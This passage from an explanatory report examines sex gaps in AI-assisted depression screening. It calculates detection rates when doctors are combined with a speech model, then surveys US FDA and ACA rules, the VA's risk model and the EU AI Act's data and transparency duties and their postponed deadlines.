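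The table combines the Swedish figures with the one-cue model trained on DAIC-WOZ, which finds 67% of depressed women and 47% of depressed men. The calculation treats the doctors' errors as independent of the model's.

| | Depressed women found | Depressed men found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 44% | 35% | 9 points |
| Doctors and model, either one finds the person | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
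| Doctors see only the people whom the model flags | 29% | 16% | 13 points |

With the model as an extra route to care, the gap between women and men nearly doubles, and yet both are much better off. A regulator who held the model back until it worked equally well for both would leave 38 more of every 100 depressed women undetected, and 31 more of every 100 depressed men. With the model as a gate in front of the doctor, everyone is worse off than before, men most of all in proportion. The same error rates do good in one clinic and harm in the other. (The benefit to men would shrink if the doctors and the model missed the same men, for example those who hide their symptoms from both.)

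Sorting X-rays by priority comes closer to deciding who gets care, which is why Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues worry about it, although they also cite early evidence that AI reduces missed diagnoses overall. Wong and colleagues want their postpartum model to prompt more screening, not replace questionnaires. Their results also show how a fairness correction can reduce the care patients receive. Reweighing cut the difference in flags between minority and non-Hispanic White patients from 24 points to 2, although minority patients' odds of screening positive were 1.4 to 1.5 times as high.

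### What the rules require

US law does not require medical devices to perform equally well for women and men before they are sold. In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines for computer-aided detection did not list sex among the variables that should describe a test population. The FDA issued guidance on sex-specific data in clinical studies of devices in 2014, and in a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices it recommended that manufacturers report performance for subgroups, including by sex. Such guidance is not binding. Cho says that Korea's regulator, which has begun to review digital therapeutics, does not require an analysis by sex either.

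In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars sex discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including hospitals and clinics that use screening tools. A 2024 rule requires these providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use sex, race, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule sets no limits on error rates and does not require testing by sex. It also fits speech models badly, because a model that picks up gender from pitch may not appear to use sex, while a tool with a separate threshold for men clearly does. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for unequal effects concerned employment, but opponents of the health rule could use its reasoning.

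The VA said in 2024 that it was testing all candidate versions of its own model to ensure that they estimate risk fairly across demographic groups. A bill Senator Jon Tester introduced that September would have required the model to include risk factors weighted for women, according to Government Executive. Like the critics, the bill addressed the model's inputs, not how many at-risk women it found.

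Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

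These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts patients in emergency care, have until December 2, 2027. AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which include many medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. Software that supports a diagnosis of depression would usually belong to the second group. Cho writes that the EU treats AI for mental health as medium-risk. The Act has no such category, but it resembles the middle classes of EU device law.

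Article 10 sets no limit on the gap between women and men, and representative data would not close it. A representative sample of adults contains more depressed women than depressed men, so a calibrated score built on it could still miss a larger share of the depressed men, as in the earlier calculation.
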